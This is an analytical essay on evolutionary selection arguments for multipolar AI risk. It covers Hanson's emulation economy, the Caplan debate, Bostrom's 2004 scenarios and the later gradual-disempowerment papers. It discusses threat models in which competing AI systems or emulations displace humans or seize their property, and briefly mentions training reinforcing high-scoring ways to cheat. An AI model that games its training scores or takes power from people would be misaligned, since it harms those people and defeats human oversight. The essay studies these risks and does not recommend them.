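# Multipolar AI risk before 2022, and whether the later selection arguments were new

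## What a selection argument is, and how to tell a break from an acceleration

A selection argument about artificial intelligence (AI) is a claim about how competition changes a population. If many AI systems, or many firms and states that use them, differ, copy what works and succeed unequally, the kinds that spread fastest will come to make up most of the population, whatever their makers wanted. If those kinds serve human welfare badly, people may lose control of the future even though nobody chose that result and no single system seized power.

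The economist Robin Hanson made a version of the selection argument in the 1990s about computer copies of human brains, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made another in 2004. After 2022, a series of papers made the argument far more prominent. We need some vocabulary, a little algebra and a clear idea of what would count as a break to tell whether those papers broke with the earlier versions or brought more people to the argument.

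### One power or many

Selection needs competitors, so the argument starts from a multipolar scenario, a future in which several powers with advanced AI compete and none controls the rest. *Multipolar Scenarios*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and rationality, defines it as one where no single AI or agent takes over the world. The opposite is a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines this as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level" that can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxation and territory.

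Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic, a friendly superintelligent machine and even a moral code that enforces itself. A singleton may contain many independent agents with conflicting aims, as a liberal state does. A scenario is multipolar only if nothing has effective control over all the competitors. Two rival states with one AI system each would therefore count as multipolar, and a million AI agents under one effective world authority would be a singleton.

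Which future arrives depends partly on the length of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In a fast takeoff, lasting days or weeks, the leading project may finish before its rivals have started, and Bostrom thought a singleton was a plausible result of such a decisive lead. In a slow takeoff, lasting years, rivals have time to buy, copy or steal the leader's methods. Speed doesn't settle the outcome, though, because states could unite during a slow takeoff, and two laboratories could go through a fast one at the same pace. The selection argument still fits a slow takeoff better, since selection needs a population and enough time to act on it.

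### Three conditions, and three places where they may hold

The usual statement of the conditions for selection comes from biology. In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's scheme to three principles: individuals differ (variation), the different types survive and reproduce at different rates (unequal success), and offspring resemble their parents in this respect (inheritance). While all three hold, the population will change. Lewontin pointed out that inheritance doesn't have to be genetic and that any form would do, including culture. Selection doesn't need scarcity either. If two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can use, their proportions will still shift when one divides faster.

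One of Lewontin's examples involves no organisms. Experimenters let RNA molecules replicate in a test tube with a chemical that hinders copying. A resistant variant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the ordinary kind every 4.1. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the variant's advantage depended on its surroundings.

That generality lets anyone apply the argument to software, as Hendrycks (2023) later did with these same conditions in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. It also makes the argument easy to apply loosely. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) examines cases where the three-part summary fails, and most of his corrections make it easier for AI to qualify. Variation need not be random, so deliberate design changes count, as does breeding by human choice. Copies need only resemble their originals more than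 they resemble a random member of the population. A difference in speed is enough: if every individual of both types leaves exactly two offspring, the type that completes its life cycle sooner still takes over. One correction makes it harder for AI to qualify. When some individuals die off faster than others and none reproduce, the mix changes, but Godfrey-Smith considers such culling only a part of natural selection.

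People who expect selection to shape AI may mean selection in any of three places, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

During training, the competitors are candidate policies, which are rules for what to do in each situation. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, a scoring rule rates the results, and the training procedure strengthens whatever internal computations led to high scores. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats those computations as the things under selection. A computation gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes gets it strengthened. For example, one that makes a robot pick up rubbish will gain influence if picking up rubbish scores well. Training adjusts a single network rather than a population of separate creatures, and the network keeps its past adjustments, so inheritance is nearly automatic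 and variation is more likely to be lacking. The essay suggests that many current models finish training without learning certain high-scoring ways to cheat because they never happened to try them. The developer selects through the scoring rule, and again when testing the result and deciding whether to release it.

Among finished AI agents, the unit of selection is a model with its copies and descendants. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes how such lineages meet the conditions for selection. They multiply when people deploy them or train new models on their outputs, vary through training, and compete for computing power, capital and attention. Selection can happen even if no agent wants descendants, as long as people keep running some models and drop others.

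The selection argument about firms and states could hold even if every AI system were perfectly obedient, because the competitors are the organisations that use AI. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, had already dropped the assumption that firms maximise profit and treated the economy as an "adoptive mechanism" that selects whichever firms do well. In this account, imitation plays the role of heredity and innovation the role of mutation. So if a firm earns more by handing its decisions to AI, it will grow or its rivals will copy it, even if no manager wants an economy run by machines.

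States fit less well, because they are few, last a long time and rarely produce new states. One response is to measure wealth or territory instead of the number of states, and to define fitness as how fast a type of entity increases its numbers or resources relative to its rivals. A bolder response is to deny that selection requires reproduction. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*, from October 2026, offers simulations in support of that view. But the paper is about the origin of life, and it is unclear whether the result applies to some two hundred states.

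Selection pressures in different places can also oppose each other. Lewontin describes a fungus in which a mutant particle crowds out the normal one inside the cell, but cells die when the mutant has completely replaced the normal form, so neither form disappears. Similarly, a habit that scores well in training might ruin a product once customers use it.

### How fast a small advantage works

Take two types, A and B, whose numbers grow at constant rates a and b. At time t there are A₀e^(at) of the one and B₀e^(bt) of the other. Divide, and write s for the difference a − b:

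A(t) / B(t) = (A₀ / B₀) × e^(st)

The left side is the odds of A against B. These odds multiply by e^(st), and only the difference between the growth rates matters, not their size. Solving for the time gives

t = (1/s) × ln(final odds / starting odds)

which is also the approximation that LibreTexts' *One-Locus Models of Selection* derives for genes under weak selection.

If type A starts at 1% of the population, at odds of 1 to 99, and grows 5 percentage points a year faster than B, it reaches half the population when e^(0.05t) = 99. The natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6, so this takes about 92 years, and reaching 99% takes another 92. If the same advantage holds per month, A reaches half in 92 months, which is under eight years. For the resistant RNA in the test tube, the formula gives about 26 minutes.

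Most of the wait comes early. Type A needs 48 of its 92 years to grow from 1% to 10%, and a type that starts at one in a million needs 276 years to reach half. Barton (2016) makes the general point in lecture notes on population genetics that a favoured type that starts out very rare takes far longer to reach a noticeable share than to pass through the middle range. Anyone who watches only the shares will see little change for a long time and then a lot of change quickly.

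The losing type does not have to shrink, either. If B grows by 2% a year and A by 7%, B's numbers multiply about sixfold over those 92 years while its share falls from 99% to half. The algebra therefore shows only that B's share falls. A selection argument needs a further premise to conclude that human values will be lost, for instance that both types depend on the same limited land, energy or income, or that political power depends on share. Each author has to supply that premise separately.

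The model also assumes that the advantage lasts, that copying is faithful and that nobody intervenes. All three assumptions are open to doubt.

Suppose the laggards learn, so that A's 5% lead shrinks by a twentieth of its current size each year. A's total gains are then so small that it never exceeds 2.7% of the population. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) proves a more general result. Where behaviour is fixed, the delay before a rare type spreads grows roughly as the logarithm of one over its starting share, divided by its advantage, and so has no upper limit. Where the laggards can learn and pass on what they learned, the expected delay has an upper limit, and the advantage disappears as the two lineages become alike. In that model the population ends up with the winning behaviour either way, by replacement or by learning. A firm that is slow to automate, for example,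 may survive by automating, so the result is little comfort to anyone worried about the behaviour itself.

Copying errors weaken selection but don't necessarily stop it. Suppose A has a 5% advantage over B but loses 1% of its number to B each year through bad copies. A will grow to 80% of the population and stay there. If it loses 5% a year, the errors cancel the advantage and A doesn't spread. Software copies exactly, so the assumption of accurate copying fits AI agents better than almost any living thing. It fits firms less well, because an imitator often can't tell which of the leader's practices made it successful.

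Intervention changes s itself. A tax that lowers type A's growth by five points halts the process, and Bostrom listed the ability to deliberately reshape what the population is rewarded for as an advantage of a singleton. Something weaker than a singleton might be enough. In Lo and Zhao's coevolution model, AI systems of one lineage sometimes all fail together, and people help decide which to restore. Selection can then favour systems that help people, even if this somewhat slows their own growth, provided that people accurately direct their help to those systems and the systems still depend on it. Benefits that go to everyone are not enough, because a lineage that does nothing for people gets them too. The protection may not last, because selection can also favour systems that restore themselves and people who leave the checking to others.

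### The revival after 2022, and three tests

"Revival after 2022" refers to the return of this reasoning to the centre of the debate on AI risk. The revival is usually dated from Hendrycks's paper of March 2023, and it includes a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues on gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces human participation. In April 2026 Müller, Steels and Szathmáry made the argument in *Evolvable AI*, published in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. They separated "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. The philosopher Maarten Boudry objected that they had overstated how close the danger was. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) answered that breeding under human control can also go wrong, since breeders judge by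 outward behaviour and may miss rare catastrophic failures. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accepted the distinction but asked for measurable thresholds, because regulators could hardly use it without them.

The critics have mostly argued in evolutionary terms too. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry agreed that the debate would benefit from more evolutionary thinking. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) holds that organisms evolved a drive to dominate because they had to compete for resources, whereas people select AI for being useful, so AI should not develop one. This objection concerns what does the selecting and does not challenge the three conditions.

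Three tests can show whether the later selection arguments were a break from earlier work. The most important is whether their premises are new. A new example would not pass this test, nor would a more alarming conclusion drawn from assumptions that Hanson or Bostrom had already made.

Another test is whether the authors and their citations are new. Citations can establish that an argument descends from earlier work, but their absence is weaker evidence of novelty than it seems, because people rediscover ideas. Lo and Zhao's review of evolutionary work on AI safety goes back to a 1991 essay by Farmer and Belin, who argued that self-reproducing artificial life could evolve beyond human control. The review mentions neither Hanson nor Bostrom's 2004 essay. So an argument may be old even if the people making it arrived at it independently or through different sources.

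The remaining test is whether the share of researchers who hold the view changed. Müller and colleagues made roughly this kind of claim when they wrote that debates on AI safety had "underappreciated" evolvable AI. A count of papers cannot settle whether the share changed, because people cite arguments they reject and because the whole field grew after 2022. If the field and the number of papers about the view both grew tenfold, the share would not change.

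The revival of selection arguments would be a break if the later arguments rested on new premises, and an acceleration if they rested on old premises but had new authors or persuaded a larger share of researchers. These tests may well give different answers. The premises should then count most, because an argument can gain many supporters without changing.

The texts span thirty years and seldom share a vocabulary, so comparing their premises requires asking the same five questions of each. The first is what varies, which could be copied brains, policies, agents or institutions. The second is what the competitors copy, whether a whole mind, a software file or a way of doing business. The third is what selects among them, such as a market, a war or a training procedure. The fourth is how fast selection happens, which in the model means how large s is and whether it is measured per year or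 per hour. The fifth is what remedy the author proposes, which is often the best clue to the mechanism. A writer who asks for better scoring rules is probably thinking of selection in training, while one who asks for a treaty or a world government is thinking of selection among states, where making any single machine obedient would not help much.

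## Hanson's economy of brain emulations, 1994 to 2016

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, guessed that copying a brain might be easier than designing intelligent software, and so might come first. Nine years of AI research had left him thinking that such software might be one of the hardest things anyone ever tries to design. To copy a brain, engineers would need a good model of its small parts, such as cells and synapses, and a way to record how those parts connect in one particular person. A computer running the whole model would then act as that person does, even if nobody understood how the thinking worked. Hanson compared this to moving a program to a new kind of machine without rewriting it. He called the resulting emulation an upload, and later an em.

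Hanson's economic argument depends on this guess. If nobody can write software as capable as a person, human thinking stays scarce however good other machines become, and most wealth still consists of people's ability to work. Emulations would supply that thinking, so investors should pay for them as soon as emulations work well enough to hold a job. Hanson expected a sharp transition from that point.

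### How a few willing copies set the wage

Hanson thought that selection also acts on human values, but slowly. Over enough generations, people who want large families should outnumber the rest. His example was the Hutterites, an American religious group that had averaged nine children per family for a century. But technology and the economy now change too fast for births to keep up. Emulations would remove that limit, because a copy of a trained adult needs no upbringing or schooling. Their number could grow as fast as factories can make the hardware, provided somebody pays for it.

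Hanson's main example is an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't care whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The original will keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy will start with nothing. Hanson supposes that she might agree if she thought the copy's life would be worth living, which would depend on whether a lawyer's wage, plus interest on any starting money, covered some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy doesn't need starting money, because it can borrow the price of its own brain and body and repay the loan from its earnings.

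The following figures are illustrative and not Hanson's. Ten thousand human contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year each, and clients spend the same $1 billion a year on contract law whatever a lawyer costs. Running an emulation costs $15,000 a year, including hardware repayments. There are three emulated lawyers. Ann wants another $45,000 a year before she considers a copy's life worth living, Ben wants $16,000 and Carla wants $15,000. The lowest wages they would accept are therefore $60,000, $31,000 and $30,000.

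At $100,000 all three agree to be copied, and the new lawyers bid the wage down. At $60,000 there is work for about 16,700 lawyers, and Ann stops agreeing to be copied. Ben and Carla continue until the wage is close to $31,000 and about 32,000 lawyers have work. The profession has more than tripled in size. Every human lawyer who won't work for $31,000 has left, as have Ann's copies, so almost everyone still practising is a copy of Ben or Carla.

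Ben matters even if Carla ends up with most of the copies, because if she were the only willing emulation, she could stop copying herself at a wage just under Ann's $60,000 and keep the difference. Hanson addressed this in a footnote, which defines "a few" willing emulations as enough that they can't conspire to keep wages up. Even if most emulations refuse to make copies at such wages, their refusal has no effect as long as the willing ones compete.

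Hanson expected several things to slow the process. Early emulations would lack good bodies, so programmers would feel the competition before janitors did. A large family of identical minds might do badly in creative trades, although clients might like a standard, predictable lawyer. New workers also learn most of a job from colleagues, which takes time. In a trade where no emulation had training, copying would begin once the wage covered the cost of learning it. Some families might manage their copying centrally, so that they could sell their labour above cost and recover their training costs.

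### Which values spread

The wage argument is also a selection argument, because emulations have different preferences and each copy keeps those of its original. In the illustration, Ann's preferences nearly vanish from the profession even though nobody's preferences change. Hanson concluded that the dominant values would soon be those of the few early emulations most willing to work for little, people "who value life even when life is hard". After that, values could change only as fast as an individual emulation's values shift with age or under extreme circumstances.

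Lenders would speed this up. At a wage of $70,000, one of Ann's copies has $10,000 a year to spare if something goes wrong, while one of Carla's has $40,000. A lender who foresees lower wages won't lend to Ann. Hanson expected investors to seek out capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", because they would be the most likely to repay. Biological selection doesn't anticipate future conditions in this way. He added that someone might use drugs or even torture to change an emulation's values, rerunning the experiment from the same starting point until it worked. He didn't advocate this, and he suspected that people already vary enough to make it unnecessary.

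Hanson argued that, over many generations, the advantage would go to the lineage of emulations with the highest long-run return on its wealth, rather than the one that copies itself most, because copies cost money. Copies, new skills and even leisure all count as investments. An emulation that copies itself for the joy of it makes copies that earn less than they cost, so its lineage becomes numerous for a while and then falls behind. One that is reluctant to copy itself misses profitable copies, and its lineage also falls behind. Because returns compound, a lineage that earns 10% a year will hold about ten times as much after fifty years as one that started with the same wealth and earns 5%, and it can then afford more copies as well.

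Hanson expected emulations to give up only "frills" that add too little to long-run productivity, so leisure would survive if it made people work better. But most people would not consider everything on the list a frill. Children would be a poor investment when anyone can copy a trained adult cheaply. Fear of death would also be a handicap. Suppose a new copy has a small chance of a large payoff, and will otherwise run out of money and lose its hardware. Emulations who regard losing the hardware as dying will not take the chance. Hanson expected the prevailing attitude to be that it is something like forgetting a party because you were drunk.

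In Hanson's account, a falling share becomes a loss for workers because they all sell in the same market, where the most willing ones set the wage for everybody. This doesn't apply to people who live on property. Total wealth rises in his scenario even as wages fall, so someone with shares, land or a stake in loans to emulations could stop working and still grow richer. He advised readers to diversify their assets beforehand. If voters demanded action, he preferred taxing emulations and their copies and giving the proceeds to those who lost out, though he noted that, if each copy is counted separately, the tax would take from the poor to pay the relatively rich.

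Hanson opposed a ban on emulations. He argued that without a world government or strong treaties, some country would develop them anyway. Hardware would also get cheaper during the delay, so the transition would be more sudden, and the first few dozen people to be emulated might fill almost every kind of job.

### From one wage to a whole economy

In a later paper, Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, put the wage argument into a standard growth model:

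Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ, where L = H + U

Here Y is output, A is the general level of technology, K is ordinary capital and M is ordinary computers. Labour, L, is the sum of human labour, H, and machine labour, U. While machine workers are too expensive to build, U is zero and wages rise with output per person. Once they are worth building, investors fund them until another machine worker would earn no more than another ordinary computer. If interest rates hold steady, wages must then fall at the same rate as computer prices.

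Under Hanson's cautious figures, that price halves every two years, and so do wages. Output grows by 45% a year instead of 4.3%. Income per worker can collapse during this boom because the number of machine workers grows even faster than output, doubling about every ten months. Humans who keep a constant share of all capital get richer nearly as fast as the economy grows. The result is the same whether the machines are free agents repaying their loans or somebody's property. Human wages recover in only one variant, where customers insist that real people provide some services.

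Hanson (2016) built on this in *The Age of Em*, which describes a society of emulations in detail. He assumed that emulations are cheap and then asked, topic by topic, what accepted theories in economics, physics, psychology and other fields imply about a world that contains them. When he had to pick a number, he chose the most likely or the simplest value. He usually assumed competitive markets with little regulation, and the selection argument depends heavily on that assumption.

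If a thousand scanned humans competed for jobs and their minds could be usefully adjusted in a thousand ways, Hanson expected almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and its utilities. He called such wages Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output.

The book gives more weight to ability than Hanson did in 1994, when the trait that spread was willingness. Most wages go to the copies of about a thousand people, who are roughly as select as billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. Based on research into what makes people productive, Hanson expected them to be mostly smart, conscientious, married, religious early risers who work perhaps twelve hours a day. Short-lived copies called spurs do most of the work. An emulation makes a spur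 at the start of the workday, and the spur retires or ends before the day is over. Emulations regard a spur that ends as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember, the attitude to death that Hanson predicted in 1994.

The economy in the book doubles every month. Hanson estimated this rate in two ways. First, some 3D printers could make half of their own parts in about three days, which suggested that factories might reproduce themselves within weeks or months. Second, if the next jump in growth is as large as those that came with farming and industry, the doubling time falls to between a week and a month. Hanson called this second estimate a weak clue. Caplan, a critic discussed below, quotes both estimates on the economics site Econlib. The whole era may last only a year or two, but the typical emulation thinks a thousand times faster than a human, so its inhabitants would experience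 it as a thousand years or more.

Ordinary humans earn nothing by working in this world, but they originally owned everything it grew from. Anyone who kept a constant share of an economy that doubled monthly would be about four thousand times richer after a year. Hanson expected humans' share of income to fall slowly, so they would still gain enormously. He called it "a reasonable hope" that humans would become the retirees of the new world. Today's workers don't kill retirees and take their savings, partly because this would threaten the laws and banks that workers also rely on, and partly because they know and like some retirees. Hanson had used the same reasoning in 1994 when he advised against segregating emulations or treating them as property.

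### Why Hanson does not call it a catastrophe

In this future most minds earn little more than their running costs, rarely raise children and routinely end their own copies. Hanson defends it partly by arguing that poor emulations needn't suffer hunger, pain, sickness or grime, and would spend their leisure in beautiful virtual places. He also points out that most humans before the industrial era lived near subsistence, and he thinks most emulations would consider it good to be an emulation.

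That last point is weaker than it looks, because the emulations who agree to make copies are the ones who find such a life worth living. The population would therefore be content whether or not anyone else would call that life good.

Hanson also defends emulations by asking people to examine their own values before rejecting them. *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book, drew on Hanson's economics, and *Superintelligence 18*, a post from an online reading group on the book, quotes his comparison with parents who disown their children. Hanson says a parent who wants to disown a son for refusing to fight for his country should first ask whether patriotism is a core value or just an opinion they have picked up, and should look carefully at the son's life. He expects many people alive now to despise the ways of emulations, as foragers despised those of farmers and farmers despised those of industry.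 He asks them to find out first what emulations enjoy and take pride in. If they still want to disown such descendants, he says, "I cannot confidently say you are wrong."

Hanson uses the comparison to ask readers to look carefully before judging. It doesn't show that the emulations' values are good, and he doesn't claim that it does. The comparison also fits badly in one respect, because a parent who disowns a child is judging someone who already exists, while people who reject the emulation era are deciding whether to bring it about.

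Both defences rest on Hanson's view, set out in the book's *Introduction*, that our age is a "dreamtime" in which wealth lets people behave in ways that selection would normally eliminate. His main evidence is low fertility in rich countries. If he is right, strong selection is the normal condition of life, and modern values have flourished during a short break from it. The blogger Scott Alexander accepted this picture but drew the opposite moral. In a passage that Hanson quotes in *Caplan Debate Status*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, Alexander treats the dreamtime as the reason art, philosophy and love can exist, and fears that competition will soon destroy them.

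### Caplan's objections

The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, granted the technology for the sake of argument but published ten criticisms of the social science on Econlib in June 2016. One bears directly on the selection argument. Caplan argued that employers who could copy anyone would pick the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. Hanson had worked out the love lives, politics and rituals of emulations by analogy with ordinary humans, and Caplan thought such selection would make most of the detail wrong. He also expected owners to keep emulations as slaves and motivate them with terror.

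In his Overcoming Bias post *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson answered that most people in history have not been slaves, even where competition was strong, and that threats of pain seem to help only with routine physical work. Caplan replied on Econlib (2016) that the research on such threats covers workers who are free to quit, whereas Stalin's nuclear scientists were not free to quit and built a bomb quickly. He also argued that harsh punishment wastes workers when the owner can't tell how much each could have produced, but that an owner with thousands of copies of the same few people would know this very well.

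Hanson then challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book, and Caplan judged them 80% wrong. Hanson reviewed Caplan's judgements in his Overcoming Bias post *Caplan Audits Age of Em* and counted 63%. Half of the disagreements came from the assumption that emulations are literally robot-like, and without it the figure would have been 31%.

Hanson and Caplan agreed that competition selects the most productive combination of people, training and working habits, and differed only about what the most productive worker is like. Hanson pointed out that today's best workers are nothing like robots, but those workers can resign, so they are weak evidence about workers who can't. Caplan relied on one striking case, and conceded that Soviet and Nazi slave labour was normally unproductive. Hanson also summarised the research on slavery, but Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, found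 some of his statements "simply wrong". Hanson's 1994 paper is closer to Caplan's view than his book is, because the lenders in the paper look for pliable people. If Caplan is right, selection works just as Hanson described, but emulations fare much worse and human owners stay safely in charge.

Caplan's objection about the human retirees is harder to answer. Emulations think so fast that many generations would pass in one human year, so a small risk in each generation soon becomes a large one for humans. If each generation had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, Caplan calculated, the chance over a year would be around 40%. This implies about a hundred generations a year. At the book's typical speed, with 25 years to a generation, there would be forty, and the chance would be 18% in the first year and more than 50% within four years. The calculation assumes that the risk never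 declines, but institutions that survive a few generations might grow sturdier.

Hanson replied that he had offered a hope, not a guarantee, and that he could say little about what would follow the em era. The two debated publicly that October. Caplan reported afterwards on Econlib (2016) that Hanson saw a 30% chance of emulations exterminating mankind within a year of their creation. Hanson commented that he had meant at most 30%. A risk of up to 30% is large for a scenario that he declines to call a catastrophe, and all the good outcomes he predicts for humans depend on their keeping their property.

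Caplan also rejected monthly doubling of the economy. He thought one in a million was a generous probability for it, even if emulations arrived. He expected that removing each bottleneck would expose another. Hanson answered that farming and industry had overcome such obstacles before. The selection argument does not depend on monthly doubling. Wages fall whenever makers can add workers faster than demand for labour grows, and in Hanson's model they fall with growth of 45% a year.

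### When the copied workers are AI systems

Hanson's scenario starts from the guess that emulations would come before human-level AI built by the usual methods, and that guess has fared badly. He called it "the key" in Overcoming Bias' *Researcher Returns Diminish*, where he argued that at past rates such AI should take centuries. The book assumes that AI is less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive. An early review, Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016), listed the difficulty of understanding intelligence among the book's most uncertain assumptions. Since then, AI systems trained on data have taken on a good deal of paid work, and nobody has emulated a human brain. When language models such as GPT-3 were already making news, Hanson still guessed in *When will computers be smarter than humans?* that emulations were "a bit more likely" to reach human level first.

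The change weakens the wage argument least. Developers can copy a trained model exactly, and the growth model covered machine workers of any kind. Consent no longer matters, because the owner of a model doesn't have to pay it a wage that makes its life worth living. In the lawyer example, this removes Carla's $15,000 and leaves only the $15,000 for hardware. How close prices come to the hardware cost depends on competition among developers. A developer with no rival could keep its price higher, as Carla could without Ben.

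The selection of values changes much more. Every emulation, however extreme, began as a person with a human range of wants. But developers produce the variation among AI systems through training, and then developers and customers choose among the results. Caplan's prediction of docile workers fits AI systems better than emulations, since nobody has to find a docile human first. Hanson's claim about long-run return holds only if AI systems can own wealth and spend it on copies of themselves. As long as companies own the systems, they receive the profit from each copy, so selection for return acts on companies.

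Hanson's moral defence of emulations needed the most change to cover AI. He wrote, in the article on computers and human intelligence, that a world of emulations "contains much more of what most of us would count as human value" than one of AIs built on language models. He still extended the defence to AI in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), arguing that future AIs are "literally our descendants". In his view, culture rather than DNA has for thousands of years transmitted most of what shapes human behaviour, and people are now giving AIs their art, law, humour and love of liberty. He regards fear of AI as a misplaced instinct about rivals, because natural selection favours creatures that indulge their descendants, even strange ones.

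Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* defines a thing's descendants as any similar things that it causes to exist later. He accepts that novels and even kicked pebbles qualify, though he considers pebbles poor descendants because they inherit so little. The definition is consistent, but a parent's love for a child doesn't carry over to an AI just because one word covers both. And if selection favours an instinct, that explains why the instinct is common but doesn't show that anyone ought to follow it.

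In some recent posts on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson recommends selection as a cure for cultural drift. He thinks the dominant world culture has drifted into harmful habits, above all low fertility, because too little selects against them. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he expects the wages of AIs or emulations to fall to subsistence if regulation allows it. Poverty, disease and war could then kill them off as they did our ancestors, which would restore the missing selection pressure. In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, he says we should be "eager, not reluctant" for this, and objects to strong controls on such minds as something close to slavery.

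One reader replied under that post that a prehistoric hunter-gatherer would still recognise families, love and beauty in the modern world, but would recognise nothing in a future of spotless, empty houses kept by AIs that care only about housekeeping. This objection is stronger against Hanson's view of AI than it would have been against his view of emulations, because an emulation starts out with a human mind.

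### Hanson's answers to the five questions

Hanson's emulations vary in human character, especially in the lowest wage at which they will agree to be copied. Each copy is a whole adult mind, with its skills and values intact. A labour market selects among the emulations, helped by lenders who try to predict which will succeed.

The speed of selection depends on which trait is spreading. Suppose emulations willing to copy double every month, as the book's economy does, and the unwilling don't copy at all. By the formula for two growing types, a willing type that starts as one in a thousand reaches half the population in ten months. A type that grows 5% faster than its rivals because it invests slightly better needs almost seventeen years, and Hanson expected the whole era to last a year or two. Selection for willingness could therefore finish within the era without any help. For the best long-run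 investors to come to dominate the economy in that time, as Hanson also predicted, would require either large differences in return or lenders who can identify the better investors early.

Hanson proposed diversified savings, a tax on copies if politics required one, and shared laws and markets that give emulations a stake in everyone's property rights. These remedies protect people from the effects of selection but are not meant to stop it.

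## Bostrom on evolution and multipolar outcomes, 2004 and 2014

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, drew on Hanson's economics of emulations but proposed a very different remedy. He argued that if competition is leading to a terrible outcome, people can escape it only by taking control of selection. He had circulated a draft in May 2001, and Hanson was one of three people he thanked for comments.

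Bostrom's argument is conditional throughout. He claims that nobody has strong evidence on whether evolution will eliminate everything people care about, and asks what anyone could do if it were going to.

### Why past progress is weak evidence

Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, after the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. Evolution led from simple replicators to conscious, reasoning animals, and culture and technology have since made people richer and longer-lived. The Panglossian expects this progress to continue.

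One reply is that the record may be luck. Suppose that on 99.9% of the planets where life arose, it died out before anyone evolved who could wonder about its origin. Everyone who does wonder would live on one of the remaining planets and look back on an unbroken run of success, whether such success was nearly inevitable or extremely rare. This reply works for the origin of intelligence, but less well for the past few centuries. People in 1700 could wonder about their origins too, so the fact that we exist to ask doesn't explain why living standards rose after that.

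Bostrom puts more weight on another reply, which does cover recent centuries. Even if intelligent life was bound to arise, the conditions that made consciousness and enjoyment useful may not last. He sets aside sudden catastrophes and evolution towards simpler forms. In his scenarios, complexity and intelligence keep growing, but the things people value disappear.

### Mindless outsourcers and endless work

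In the outsourcing scenario, researchers learn to isolate parts of an uploaded, or emulated, mind, such as its arithmetic or its command of language, and connect them to parts of other minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and so earn more, which pushes all modules towards standardisation. An upload then finds it cheaper to rent an arithmetic module than to maintain its own skill. Later it rents a module that puts its thoughts into words, and finally an executive module that reads its goals and manages its life. Some uploads prefer to do these things themselves, like people who knit their own cardigans, but they are less efficient and lose out to the others over time.

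Eventually there may be no whole minds left, only modules and the networks that connect them. Bostrom points out that people usually deny consciousness to companies and states, which are more complex than a single mind, and see nothing wrong with erasing a piece of code, which is simpler. If the combinations of modules that won out resembled either of these, the world could contain great wealth and intelligence but nobody whose welfare matters. Bostrom does not object to silicon replacing neurons, and he would not consider a world of conscious machines that fare well a catastrophe.

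The scenario needs modules from different minds to work well together, and Bostrom himself notes that they might not. An arithmetic module may have to fit a particular language module, and both may have to fit a particular executive module, in which case a bundle of roughly human size would remain the most efficient. He refers readers to the economics of the firm, especially Ronald Coase's 1937 paper on why firms exist. Coase argued that a firm does a job itself when finding, instructing and checking an outside supplier would cost more. By the same logic, a mind would keep its own arithmetic module if translating between modules cost more than renting one saved. Fast links between digital minds should lower that cost, but nobody knows by how much.

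The scenario also requires that the resulting networks lack consciousness, which has less support. Bostrom offers the comparison with companies and code but no theory of which structures are conscious. In a 2014 note, he conceded that not knowing this makes the question hard to answer.

In the other scenario, the workers may stay conscious but lose most of what makes life worth living. People enjoy humour, love, games, art and friendship for their own sake, and they evolved to do so because it helped their ancestors reproduce. Bostrom suggests that in future the fittest may be those who do nothing but repetitive work to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

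Bostrom argues in part that present comfort depends on a temporary mismatch between what people want and what would give them the most descendants. A man who wanted as many children as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could. Few men do, because people evolved to want sex and to care for children, and seldom want descendants as such. If technology and society stayed as they are, selection would slowly remove the mismatch and, as Bostrom (2009) wrote, Malthus would "eventually be vindicated". Copying would remove the wait, as Hanson had already argued. Expansion into space wouldn't help for long, because even at the speed of light, the volume within reach grows only as the cube of time. Between year 100 and year 200, that volume would grow eightfold, while a population that doubled every year would grow by a factor of about 10³⁰.

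The mismatch doesn't explain dancing and joking, which people did long before birth control. Bostrom accepts a common evolutionary explanation, that such behaviour is a signal that is hard to fake. A peacock's tail advertises health because a sick bird couldn't grow one, and a long dance may advertise a strong body in the same way. Bostrom doubts that advanced minds would still make music to impress each other. Many displays serve to attract mates, which uploads wouldn't need to do to reproduce because they can copy themselves. An auditor who inspects a mind directly could vouch for it with far fewer resources than a display would take, much as lenders prefer bank statements to expensive watches. Many hard-to-fake signals also have no value in themselves. For example, Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed for status by publicly destroying their own wealth.

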